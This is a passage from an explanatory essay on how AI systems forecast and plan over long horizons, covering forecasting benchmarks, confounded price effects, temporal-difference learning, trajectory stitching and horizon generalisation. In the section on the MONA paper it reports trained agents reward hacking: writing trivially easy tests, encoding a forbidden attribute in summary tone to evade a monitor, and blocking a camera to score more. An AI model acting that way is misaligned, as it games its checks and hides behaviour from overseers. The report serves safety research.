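*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) separates forecasts by how long before the result they were made. Both language models and prediction markets were less accurate further ahead. Several models beat the market far in advance, but the market overtook them close to the event, as traders reacted to news. This suggests that a model's general knowledge helps relatively more before the news arrives, which fits Christiano's first step. It doesn't show how accurate models would be years ahead.

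Researchers can't quickly measure how well a model predicts distant consequences. A five-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2031, and if they test the model on past events instead, the answers may be in its training data. Old human forecasts also provide little basis for comparison. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most were too vague to check or came without probabilities, and that there was rarely a simple baseline to compare them with.

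### Forecasting ten years in a simulated city

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait for real outcomes by asking language models about simulated worlds. The models read a written report of a simulation's state and history up to a certain point, then answer questions about its future. The researchers replay the simulation 1,000 times from that point with different random events, which shows how likely each outcome was.

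A model's score is its excess error, or how much worse it does than a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, so unavoidable randomness doesn't count against it. Some of the excess may come from details missing from the report. The 24 models also used little reasoning where the researchers could control it, so these results probably understate what the models can do.

One simulation was Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity that ran without a player. When models forecast quantities that describe the city, their average excess error rose from 0.028 at three simulated years to 0.050 at ten. A simple rule that adds the changes seen in other cities to the current value had an excess error of 0.037, averaged over all forecast distances, and 11 of the 24 models beat it.

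The models did much worse in FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. Their excess error more than doubled as the predictions went from 30 to 150 turns ahead. The same kind of simple rule scored 0.070 overall, while the best model scored 0.402. The rule had an advantage because it used records of how other games developed, whereas the models had only a report from turn 60.

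Crude averages over complete histories beat every model's reasoning from a single snapshot. This supports learning from long records and fits Barak and Edelman's view that simple rules are hard to beat when predicting far ahead. However, more capable models tended to have lower errors at every distance tested, so extra skill still helped at turn 210.

The models also underestimated how high quantities could go. If a forecaster gives values that outcomes have a 25% chance of exceeding, outcomes should exceed them about a quarter of the time. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' values 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical American measles cases, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded these values 82% of the time.

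*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a similar failure in predicting AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. Forecasts based on past records are unreliable when change is faster than anything in those records.

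### Asking a language model what an action would do

A planner needs a separate forecast for each action it might take. A web-browsing agent can use a language model as its world model by prompting it to describe the page each possible click would open, then scoring the descriptions and clicking the most promising link. If the agent prompts for one click at a time and feeds each answer into the next prompt, errors can compound, as in any rollout. If it instead prompts the model to predict whether a whole sequence of clicks will end in a completed booking, it gets a single longer-range prediction.

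Lee and colleagues tested forecasts of this kind with a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. The report gave the disease's properties and the infections up to day 20. The researchers asked how many people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60 if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. They then ran the simulation at each vaccination level to find the answers.

All 23 language models in the main comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, so their forecasts captured some of the programmes' effects. Their average excess error grew from 153 people at day 40 to 191 at day 60, so the forecasts were still informative at the longest distance tested. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report. An agent with access to those equations would usually get a better forecast by running them than by relying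 on a language model's estimate.

The models made forecasts but did not choose a programme. Choosing could be easier, since even a rough forecast can show that vaccinating 90% of people prevents more infections than vaccinating 25%, but it could be harder if the options are close together or the agent has to weigh infections against the cost of the vaccine. The report also described how the disease spread and how well the vaccine worked, and nobody can give the agent such a description for most business decisions.

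### Why a good forecast can mislead a planner

Alexander distinguishes between two questions: whether the economy is likelier to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election, and whether their win would harm the economy. The answer to the first could be yes just because a bad economy in 2026 helped the Democrats win and then continued. A conditional forecast addresses only the first question, but a planner needs to know what an intervention would cause.

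Models have trouble even with conditional forecasts. In FreeCiv, Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about the period after the report and asked them to forecast again. When the fact mattered noticeably, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount, and on average their accuracy didn't improve. A shop agent with this weakness might know that a bulk order makes a cash shortage in January more likely, but not whether the discount is worth the risk.

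Even perfect conditional forecasts can mislead a planner when past decisions depended on something missing from the records. Suppose the shop's previous manager cut the price of cold drinks whenever hot weather was coming. In the records, low prices coincide with high sales, but the heat caused part of the increase. A network trained only on prices and sales will forecast well while the manager keeps setting prices this way. If the agent starts cutting prices on cool days, it will sell less than the network predicts.

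Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, work out the size of this error in a simple case. Let β be the true effect of price, meaning the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Let ξ be demand that the records leave out, and let δ measure how strongly the manager cuts prices when ξ is high. With p as the price, a model that fits the records learns the effect

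β − δ × Var(ξ)/Var(log p),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. If β is −2 and the second term equals 1, the model learns an effect of −3. It then predicts that a 10% price rise will cut sales by 25%, when the true figure is 17%. More records from the same manager don't help, because the second term doesn't depend on how many records there are.

Hong and colleagues first tested forecasting methods on real supermarket records. They couldn't observe what sales would have been at other prices, so they checked only whether each method predicted that sales would fall after a 10% price rise. The table shows four of the methods. Chronos-2 and TabPFN are general models pretrained on time series and tables, respectively. LightGBM is a standard machine-learning method, and Double ML is an econometric method for estimating effects.

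| Method | Crackers: forecast error | Crackers: cases where it predicted a fall | Cereals: forecast error | Cereals: cases where it predicted a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 36.8% | 83.4% | 49.9% | 94.2% |
| TabPFN | 38.3% | 84.4% | 38.0% | 78.8% |
| LightGBM | 38.9% | 91.5% | 36.7% | 83.8% |
| Double ML | 46.3% | 100% | 44.2% | 100% |

The most accurate forecaster in each category got the direction wrong in about one in six cases. Double ML was less accurate than most of the others but always got the direction right.

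Simulated sales of facial tissues allowed a fuller test, because the simulator could recalculate sales at any price. When discounts depended on unrecorded demand, more data generally improved the forecasts but didn't improve estimates of the price effect, unless the method had extra information to separate price from demand. When discounts didn't depend on unrecorded demand, more data generally improved both.

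The extra information came from instruments, which are variables, such as a supplier's costs, that can change the price but affect sales only through the price. Double ML uses instruments to isolate price changes unrelated to demand. But when Hong and colleagues added the instruments as inputs to the other models, estimates of the price effect got worse. For three of the models, the error was larger than if they had predicted no effect. This is probably because once a model accounts for costs, the remaining price changes mostly reflect demand, so the model attributes even more of demand's effect to price. Several of these models still forecast better with the added inputs, so a developer who picked the version with the best forecasts would have picked one that was worse for setting prices.

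*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) reports a related problem. In one comparison, Chronos-2 and an ordinary regression used the same variables, but one estimated a positive effect and the other a negative one.

These results weaken Christiano's third step, because a model can learn a lot about how the world unfolds and still misjudge what an action would change. They don't refute it for language models, because the methods in these tests learned from numbers, while a language model has also read economics textbooks, reports of price experiments and shopkeepers' explanations of why they ran a sale. It may know that raising a price usually lowers sales, even if one shop's records appear to show the opposite.

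As a possible remedy, Alexander suggests that a forecaster could list other factors that matter, such as a war or the state of the economy, and make a forecast for every combination. The forecaster would then compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but feasible for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method can correct only for factors the forecaster includes, so it would miss the effect of hot weather if the forecaster left it out.

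The shop agent could avoid the problem by experimenting. If it set the price of cold drinks at random for a few weeks, the price would no longer depend on the weather, and the agent could measure the price's effect directly. It can't do the same for a ten-year lease without waiting ten years for the result.

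## Learning from the system's own estimates of future value

An agent can learn from a decision before seeing its final result. Two years into a ten-year lease, a shopkeeper has a better idea of whether signing it was wise than she did at the start, and she can correct her original estimate towards the new one without waiting for the lease to end. Temporal-difference learning uses this idea as a training rule, and it can teach a system about rewards many steps away even when each piece of training data covers only one step.

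### How estimates spread backwards

Suppose an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives the reward r. If V(s) is its value estimate for s, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The target is r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. This is called bootstrapping because the target includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. The main alternative, Monte Carlo learning, moves V(s) towards the total discounted reward that actually followed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that Monte Carlo learning requires a whole episode, while the temporal-difference target is available after every step.

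For example, an agent moves through a corridor of 20 states, and each step takes it one state closer to the exit. The last step earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. The training data consists of single transitions in random order, so the learner never gets two consecutive steps as one sequence. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. On each pass, the learner updates each state's estimate once, using the estimates from the previous pass.

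| Passes completed | 1 step from the exit | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.387 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.387 | 0.135 |

After the first pass, only the state next to the exit has a value, because only its transition includes a reward. On the second pass, the state before it gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. After 20 passes, the state 20 steps from the exit has a value of 0.9^19, or about 0.135.

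Suppose this state also has a side door that gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the run. The agent will walk past it, because 0.135 is more than 0.1. Its planning horizon is therefore at least 20 steps, although no training sequence was longer than one step.

The agent's data covered every step of the corridor, so it didn't face unfamiliar states and training only had to connect the steps. For the shop agent to learn about January this way, its one-hour tasks would have to come from the whole period between September and January. The developer would also have to include in each hour's score the value of the shop's condition at the end of that hour. If the developer scores each hour as though the shop then closed forever, V(s′) is zero at the end of the hour and nothing later can affect the estimates.

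### How the discount limits foresight

Adding up the weights on all future rewards gives

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is known as the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. A reward at that distance still counts for a little over a third of its value, so the limit is gradual. But with γ at 0.9, a corridor state 100 steps from the exit would be worth only 0.00003, and the errors in a neural network's estimates would swamp a number that small.

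The effective horizon is measured in steps, so its length in time depends on how often the agent acts. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, which is 100 days for an agent that makes one decision a day and 100 minutes for one that makes a decision every minute.

A developer can raise γ, but this also lets more error build up. If every target is too high by b, the estimates can be too high by b/(1 − γ). If b is 0.01, the overestimate can reach 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 10 when γ is 0.999. An overestimate of 10 is ten times the reward at the exit.

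### Joining routes that nobody has travelled whole

Suppose the records show one van driving from the warehouse to the market square and another from the square to the hospital, but no van has ever driven from the warehouse to the hospital. Monte Carlo learning, using a simple table with one value per place, gives the warehouse no credit for leading to the hospital, because the first van never got there. Temporal-difference learning combines the two trips, which researchers call stitching. It uses the second trip to give the square a value, then uses the first to pass that value back to the warehouse.

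The example works because both vans pass through the same square. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that two routes almost never share an exact state in realistic settings. A fly in a room crosses its own path far less often than an ant on a sheet of paper, because the fly has an extra dimension to move in. A neural network can still stitch routes together if it gives similar states similar values, so success depends on both the update rule and how well the network generalises.

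The benchmark OGBench includes recordings made to test this. According to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), each recording covers at most 4 blocks of a maze, while test routes in the largest maze can be 30 blocks long. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) adds that each recording in the point and ant mazes lasts 200 steps and that an agent may have to join up to eight pieces.

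In a medium-sized maze where the agent is a simple moving point, *OGBench* (2024) reports success rates of 70% and 21% for two temporal-difference methods, 23% for plain imitation, and 0% for a method that learned from the outcomes within each recording. Bootstrapping can help, but one of the two methods that used it did no better than imitation. *MSPR* (2026) finds the best results on five stitching datasets with a method that also sets subgoals.

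Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared the learning rules more directly, with agents that pick up boxes on a grid and carry them to targets. In one test, the agents practised moving boxes from one quarter of a 6-by-6 board to a neighbouring quarter. They then had to move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter, which they could do by combining two moves they had practised. With one box, a temporal-difference method succeeded almost every time and two Monte Carlo methods did much worse, but the temporal-difference method never succeeded with four boxes.

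The failures came partly from positions that had never occurred during training. For example, if an agent carries one box ahead to the final quarter while others remain in the first, its value estimates can be arbitrary.

In another test, which avoided unfamiliar positions, the agents practised with three boxes, one already on its target, and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods also managed the extra box, and enlarging the network improved results more than switching to temporal-difference learning did. *QHyer* (2026) also shows a method reaching a maze goal by stitching without bootstrapping, though only in a single illustrated comparison. An agent that handles routes longer than any in its data may therefore do so because its network generalises, and only a comparison with another learning rule can show how much bootstrapping contributed.

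### Why long chains of estimates fail

In temporal-difference learning, the agent trains its estimates on other estimates, which are wrong early in training. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes temporal-difference estimates as biased but often less variable from sample to sample than Monte Carlo estimates.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured how this bias builds up in a task resembling a combination lock. The agent has to choose the right answer from two options in each of H states, and a wrong answer sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary one-step updates with 64-step updates, which add up 64 real rewards before using an estimate. With 512 states, information from the end reaches the start through about 8 estimates with 64-step updates, compared with about 512 with one-step updates. If each estimate adds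 a bias of 0.01 and there is no discount, the total bias is about 0.08 instead of about 5.

Performance fell faster with one-step updates as H rose from 256 to 4,096. The two versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors also grew with distance from the end. A developer who monitored only how well the estimates matched their targets would have missed the problem. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

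Park and colleagues then tested simulated robots on recordings with up to a billion steps. Standard methods stopped improving well short of solving the tasks, even with networks of 591 million parameters. Using more real steps per update helped on many tasks, and giving the agent subgoals helped on others, but none of the methods mastered all four tasks. Multi-step updates also rely on the recorded behaviour being nearly optimal over those steps, since the agent copies the rewards of that behaviour into its estimates.

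*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that shortening the horizon can permanently destroy information. For example, a learner that gets only separate one-week records can't distinguish two stock plans that look the same within every week but lead to different results in January.

Another way to shorten the chain is to combine estimates in halves. If γ^50 is the value of reaching a point 50 steps away, the value of a 100-step route is γ^50 × γ^50. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, split recorded routes at random points and matched the best multi-step method without having to choose a number of steps for each task. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, split routes in the middle and train the short pieces first. A route of 1,024 steps then needs ten levels of estimates.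 Their method, DCRL, also uses multi-step updates to find shortcuts between recordings. These are the success rates on five long tasks:

| Task | One-step updates | Multi-step updates | Monte Carlo | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze | 3% | 78% | 79% | 93% |
| Solving a 4-by-5 button puzzle | 19% | 92% | 47% | 100% |
| Solving a 4-by-6 button puzzle | 13% | 53% | 37% | 87% |
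| Arranging four cubes | 20% | 21% | 1% | 37% |
| Arranging eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

When Jeon and Lee trained the long pieces before the short ones, success in the maze fell from 93% to 18%. Multiplying the values of two halves is exact only when actions have fully predictable results, which is not true of most business decisions. On the cube tasks, a method with subgoals scored 74%, compared with 15% for DCRL.

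Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes the errors worse. Many temporal-difference methods use the highest estimate among the available next actions as part of their training target. That estimate tends to be too high, as does the forecast for the plan a planner chooses. The planner makes this mistake once, but here the overestimate becomes part of the target for the previous state, where the agent again picks the highest estimate. If each choice adds 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the total overestimate could reach about 10. An agent that keeps acting can try an overrated action and discover that it returns less than estimated, but an agent that learns only from recordings can't.

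Even estimates without a consistent bias can be useless for distant goals. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) analyses an agent that can step left or right along a line towards a goal. The true value of each position is minus its distance from the goal, and the random error in the estimate grows in proportion to that distance. If the typical error is 10% of the true value, the agent steps the wrong way 8% of the time when the goal is 10 steps away. At 100 steps, it does so 44% of the time, which is close to guessing, because the two positions it compares differ in value by only 2 while the typical error in each estimate is about 10.

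### Predicting one's own later judgment

Christiano proposed training a model to predict its own judgment a minute later, which would apply the same method to a language model. Suppose the shop agent puts the chance that a new supplier will work out at 60%. A minute later, after reading a complaint from another customer, it lowers the chance to 50%. Training moves the first judgment towards the second, and the second towards the one after it. If the supplier fails a month later, training moves the last judgment before the failure towards zero, and with enough similar cases the correction spreads back to the original decision.

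Two conditions from the corridor also apply here. First, real outcomes have to correct some of the judgments, because otherwise a model that always answers 50% predicts its later judgments perfectly. Second, the chain has to stay accurate over many links. A month has 43,200 minutes, so a consistent bias of 0.001 percentage points per minute would add up to 43 percentage points. Longer intervals would reduce the number of links, as 64-step updates do in the combination lock.

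Many current language-model agents don't learn this way. An older training method, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate value during each attempt. The critic is often about as large as the language model itself, which makes it expensive, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, leaves the critic out. It has the model make a group of attempts at the same task and gives each attempt the score

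(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's score, so a wasted step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the task.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces value estimates without using a critic. The method stops attempts partway and has the model continue several times from each point reached. The share of continuations that succeed is the value estimate for that point. Suppose an agent in a household simulation has to heat an egg. If six of eight continuations succeed when it is holding the egg, and two of eight succeed after it opens the wrong cupboard, the method rewards the actions that led to the egg and discourages those that led to the cupboard. It compares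 the continuations from each point separately.

Training starts near the end of successful example runs and moves the starting point back as the model becomes reliable. At each stage, the model needs only a few new actions to reach a situation it can already handle. The model's skill spreads backward much as values spread back through the corridor.

| Method | Household tasks, 1.5 billion parameters | Household tasks, 7 billion | Online shopping, 1.5 billion | Online shopping, 7 billion |
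|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (with a critic) | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO (no value estimate) | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| Du and colleagues (value from repeated continuations) | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

The critic clearly hurt the smaller model on household tasks. With the larger model, PPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on both benchmarks, but the differences are within the variation between runs. Du and colleagues' gains come from the value estimates and the changing starting points together, and their method also used example solutions.

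Every continuation runs to the end of the task, so these value estimates don't bootstrap. GRPO also scores finished attempts. Temporal-difference learning offers a way to learn about rewards that arrive after a model's longest training attempt, but neither of these methods does. Repeated continuations also require a situation that developers can restore. They can restart a simulated kitchen eight times from the same point, but they can't do that with a real shop in mid-November.

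### Getting foresight from an overseer

Developers can also train an agent on one step at a time and have someone else judge the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a safety measure. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers would reject if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to set up a hack in one step and profit from it in a later one. MONA removes the later profit from training. The agent learns to maximise

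immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps don't count, as if γ were zero.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were so easy almost any program could pass them. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

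In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then approved or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers made the applicant's nationality perfectly predict the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without using nationality.

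The third setting was a small grid in which the agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the run once it detected a box going in. With a long enough optimisation horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. With a one-step horizon and good approval, it pushed in one box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did well without blocking the camera.

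Suppose an experienced manager gives the shop agent low approval for a large September order because it would leave the shop short of cash in January. The agent learns to turn such orders down, even though it is trained only on approval for the current step. The foresight in the training signal comes from the manager. The agent may have learned to work out how an order affects cash in January, or only that the manager dislikes large orders in September. Testing the agent on a case the manager never judged, such as a large order with payment due in March, could help distinguish the two.

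MONA therefore limits what training can teach an agent about the future, but not how far ahead the agent can think. A language model may already know from pretraining that large orders cause cash shortages, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pursue hacks its training doesn't encourage. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as misleading the overseer. And if the overseer can't recognise that a plan is good, training won't teach the agent to use it. The paper's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

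The approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The hidden references to nationality came back. Christiano's chain of judgments would also let consequences influence the approval, because each judgment is trained on one that may have been made with more of the consequences known. A shop agent trained that way could learn to foresee a January shortage or to profit from a trick, even if no manager had noticed either.

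## Replacing a distant goal with a nearer one

An agent can pursue a distant goal by aiming for a nearer one on the way. Suppose a driver who has never made a trip longer than 320 kilometres wants to go from Madrid to Barcelona, which is 620 kilometres away. She can set off as if she were going to Zaragoza, which is about halfway along the same road. From there, Barcelona is within the range she knows.

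Zaragoza is a waypoint, an intermediate state on the way to a goal. Aiming for it works because the best first action towards it is also the best first action towards the goal. When this is true, skill at reaching near goals carries over to distant ones. Near goals also make it easier to tell a good step from a bad one, because errors in value estimates tend to be smaller when the goal is close.

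### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent can get this benefit without anyone supplying the waypoints. Their agent learns a distance d(s, g), which measures how hard it is to get from state s to goal g. It then picks the action that leaves the smallest remaining distance. The distance has to obey the triangle inequality,

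d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

for every possible waypoint w, so a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric if it can differ between the two directions. The shop agent needs this freedom, since it can spend $5,000 in a minute but may take months to earn it back.

One distance that Myers and colleagues use comes from the discount factor γ. Let P(g | s) be the agent's chance of being at g at each future step, discounted and added up, when it starts from s and follows the best policy. The distance is

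d(s, g) = log [P(g | g) / P(g | s)].

If the agent is certain to arrive after k steps, P(g | s) equals γ^k × P(g | g), and the distance is k × log(1/γ), which is proportional to the number of steps. Uncertainty about whether the agent will arrive increases the distance. With γ at 0.99, a 50% risk of never arriving adds as much distance as 69 more steps would.

A network can be designed so that its distances always obey the inequality. For example, it could assign each state a list of numbers and define the distance from s to g as the largest increase in any one of them. Each number's change from s to g is the sum of its changes from s to w and from w to g, and neither of those can exceed the distance for that leg. The inequality therefore holds whatever the network has learned.

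The triangle inequality limits a network's estimates even for trips it has no data on. If the network has learned that Zaragoza is three hours from Madrid and Barcelona is three hours from Zaragoza, it can't put Barcelona more than six hours from Madrid. A network without this constraint could give any answer. But the inequality only rules out distances that are too long. Straight-line distance also satisfies it, even though it can be too short when there is a wall in the way, and a robot that follows straight lines will walk into the wall instead of going round to the door.

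### The doubling argument

Myers and colleagues call a policy planning invariant if it takes the same action whether it receives the final goal or the waypoint that a planner would choose:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

The planner picks the waypoint w that minimises d(s, w) + d(w, g), the distance from the current state s to w plus the distance from w to the goal g. A planning-invariant policy gains nothing from this planner because it already acts as if it had one. Myers and colleagues prove that a policy that minimises a quasimetric distance can always have this property.

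They then prove that such a policy, if it is optimal for all nearby goals, is optimal for all goals. They call this horizon generalisation, the term that Kim and colleagues later used for language models. The proof doubles the distance again and again:

1. Assume that the policy acts optimally whenever the start and the goal are less than c apart.
2. Take a goal less than 2c away, and choose a waypoint on a shortest route that is less than c from the start.
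3. By assumption, the policy acts optimally towards the waypoint.
4. Because of planning invariance, it takes the same action towards the goal. This action is also optimal for the goal, since the waypoint lies on a shortest route.
5. The policy is therefore optimal up to 2c, and the same argument extends this to 4c, 8c and so on.

If c is 10 metres, ten doublings take the policy to about 10 kilometres.

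The argument depends on the policy mastering every near goal from every starting point. If our driver had practiced only around Madrid, she would reach Zaragoza and then get lost. Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude completely unfamiliar states from their theorem. The argument also doesn't cover the robot that follows straight lines, because it already fails at some near goals, such as one just around a corner. For the argument to cover the shop agent, the agent would have to act optimally from hour to hour in every condition the shop might reach, including the December rush and the week before a bankruptcy, so mastering one-hour tasks set only in September wouldn't be enough.

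Planning invariance alone is not enough either. An agent that always acts at random is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores its goal, but it is bad at reaching goals at any distance.

Without planning invariance, a policy can master near goals and still fail at a goal one step further away. Myers and colleagues show this by taking a policy that is optimal for every goal up to H steps away and making its first action wrong for one goal at H + 1 steps. The altered policy still passes every test up to H steps but fails at H + 1. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this policy, but the example shows that test results within the trained range can't establish how a policy will perform beyond it. Some other constraint has to link performance within that range to performance beyond it, such as a network structure that forces the network's distances to be consistent.

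### How much success survives each doubling

Real networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, so they lose some accuracy at every doubling. Myers and colleagues describe the loss with a retention factor η, the share of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance doubles. They assume that the policy always succeeds up to a distance c, which they use as the unit of length, and that η stays the same at every doubling. They then add up the success rate over all distances and call the total the policy's reach. In the worst case, it is

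1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + …

Each bracket is the width of a band of distances, and the power of η in front of it is the success rate in that band. For η below 0.5, the sum is

1 + η/(1 − 2η).

With η at 0.1, the reach is 1.125 times the trained distance, and with η at 0.4 it is 3 times. At 0.5, each band is twice as wide as the one before and half as successful, so every band adds the same amount and the reach is infinite.

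An infinite reach doesn't make the agent reliable. The sum is infinite because there are endlessly many distant goals, not because the agent reaches many of them. This table gives the success rate at different distances:

| Distance, compared with the near goals | η = 0.5 | η = 0.8 | η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (one doubling) | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 8 times (three doublings) | 12.5% | 51% | 86% |
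| 128 times (seven doublings) | 0.8% | 21% | 70% |
| 1,024 times (ten doublings) | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |

One year is about 13 doublings of one hour, so to succeed 90% of the time at one year, the shop agent would have to keep more than 99% of its success at each doubling. η may well fall as the distance grows, which would make even the table too optimistic.

### Mazes and walking robots

Myers and colleagues first tested the idea in a small maze. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each, and only 14% of the possible pairs of start and goal appeared together in any walk. They estimated distances from these walks and built two policies. One used the estimates unchanged. The other used estimates corrected by repeatedly replacing each distance with the length of the shortest route through any waypoint, until nothing changed. The corrected policy's success rate fell very little on distant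 goals, and adding a planner didn't improve it.

The correction closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The result therefore shows that the short walks contained enough information to find long routes, but it doesn't show that a neural network would find them by itself.

Neural networks did less well in the same maze. CMD-1, which builds the triangle inequality into its distances, had an η of about 0.8, while methods that used the straight-line distance between a network's internal representations had an η of about 0.5. Apart from the random policy, methods that kept more of their success on distant goals tended to gain less from a planner, as the theory predicts.

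The harder tests used simulated robots. A four-legged robot called the ant, with eight controllable joints, practised on goals at most 10 metres from its starting point. Every method did worse on goals beyond that distance, though some declined much less than others. Myers and colleagues then put an ant in a winding corridor and trained a humanoid robot, again with goals within 10 metres. They compared success at 5 metres with success at 10, then 15 with 30, and 25 with 50. In both environments, CMD-1 generalised better over distance than a standard method.

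These experiments meet the three-part test better than most. The training horizon is known, the longest tests cover five times that distance, and the two methods used the same type of training loss but computed distance differently. The far goal also influences the robot's first step, so the robot is planning further ahead, not just acting for longer.

Still, five times the distance is only a little over two doublings. A high η can also accompany a low success rate, because a fall from 10% to 8% gives the same η as a fall from 100% to 80%. The goals were also places, not outcomes such as a profitable January. Myers and colleagues extend their proofs to uncertain outcomes and to sets of acceptable end states, but leave language-based agents to future work.

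An experiment by Myers and colleagues connects this mechanism to learning from value estimates. They trained two networks on 10-step walks in an S-shaped maze, then tested them on goals more than 100 steps away. The network that did better on distant goals also made estimates that were more consistent from one state to the next, although its training didn't reward this. Consistent distances might therefore make it easier to combine short routes into longer ones.

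An agent may also become planning invariant through training. Myers and colleagues point to C-Planning, an earlier method in which a planner supplies waypoints while the agent explores. After training, the agent did about as well without the planner as with it. Its policy had apparently learned from the waypoints, much as MuZero's policy learned from the results of earlier searches.

### From seconds to years

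Christiano's list includes a more ambitious version of the same idea. A system that has learned to group seconds into minutes, and so on up to weeks, could group weeks into months and months into years in the same way, so it would never have to plan many steps at any one level. The shop agent would need 8,760 steps to plan a year as a single chain of hours. With separate levels, it could plan the 12 months, then the 4 weeks of the first month, the 7 days of the first week and the 24 hours of the first day, for a total of 47 steps.

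On this view, we should measure time spans in doublings. A hundred days is about 23 doublings of one second, and 10,000 days is about 30. A system that has learned to handle 23 doublings needs only seven more, which seems a much smaller leap than going from 100 days to 10,000.

However, the number of training examples shrinks just as fast. A year of the shop's records provides 8,760 examples of an hour and 52 of a week, but only one of a year. The grouping step would have to be almost the same at every level, because the agent has too few examples to learn a new one for the highest levels.

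It also has to keep the right details. When the shop agent turns days into weeks, it can reduce each day to sales, stock and cash. The date on which the lease ends makes no difference to any week's trading, so a step learned on days and weeks would probably drop it, and a plan for the next three years would then leave out the most important date. (This is a small instance of Ngo's objection that a year-long task is often a different task.)

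Engineers have long built hierarchical agents, in which a high-level policy sets subgoals and a low-level policy pursues them. These agents often work well, and a method with subgoals did far better than Jeon and Lee's on the cube-arranging tasks.

But researchers chose the number of levels in these systems. Christiano's proposal requires a system that adds a level its training didn't include. Jeon and Lee's method comes closest because it uses the same rule at every level to estimate a long route from its two halves, but its training covered all ten levels. A direct test would train such a system on seven levels and check whether it could build the next three by itself.

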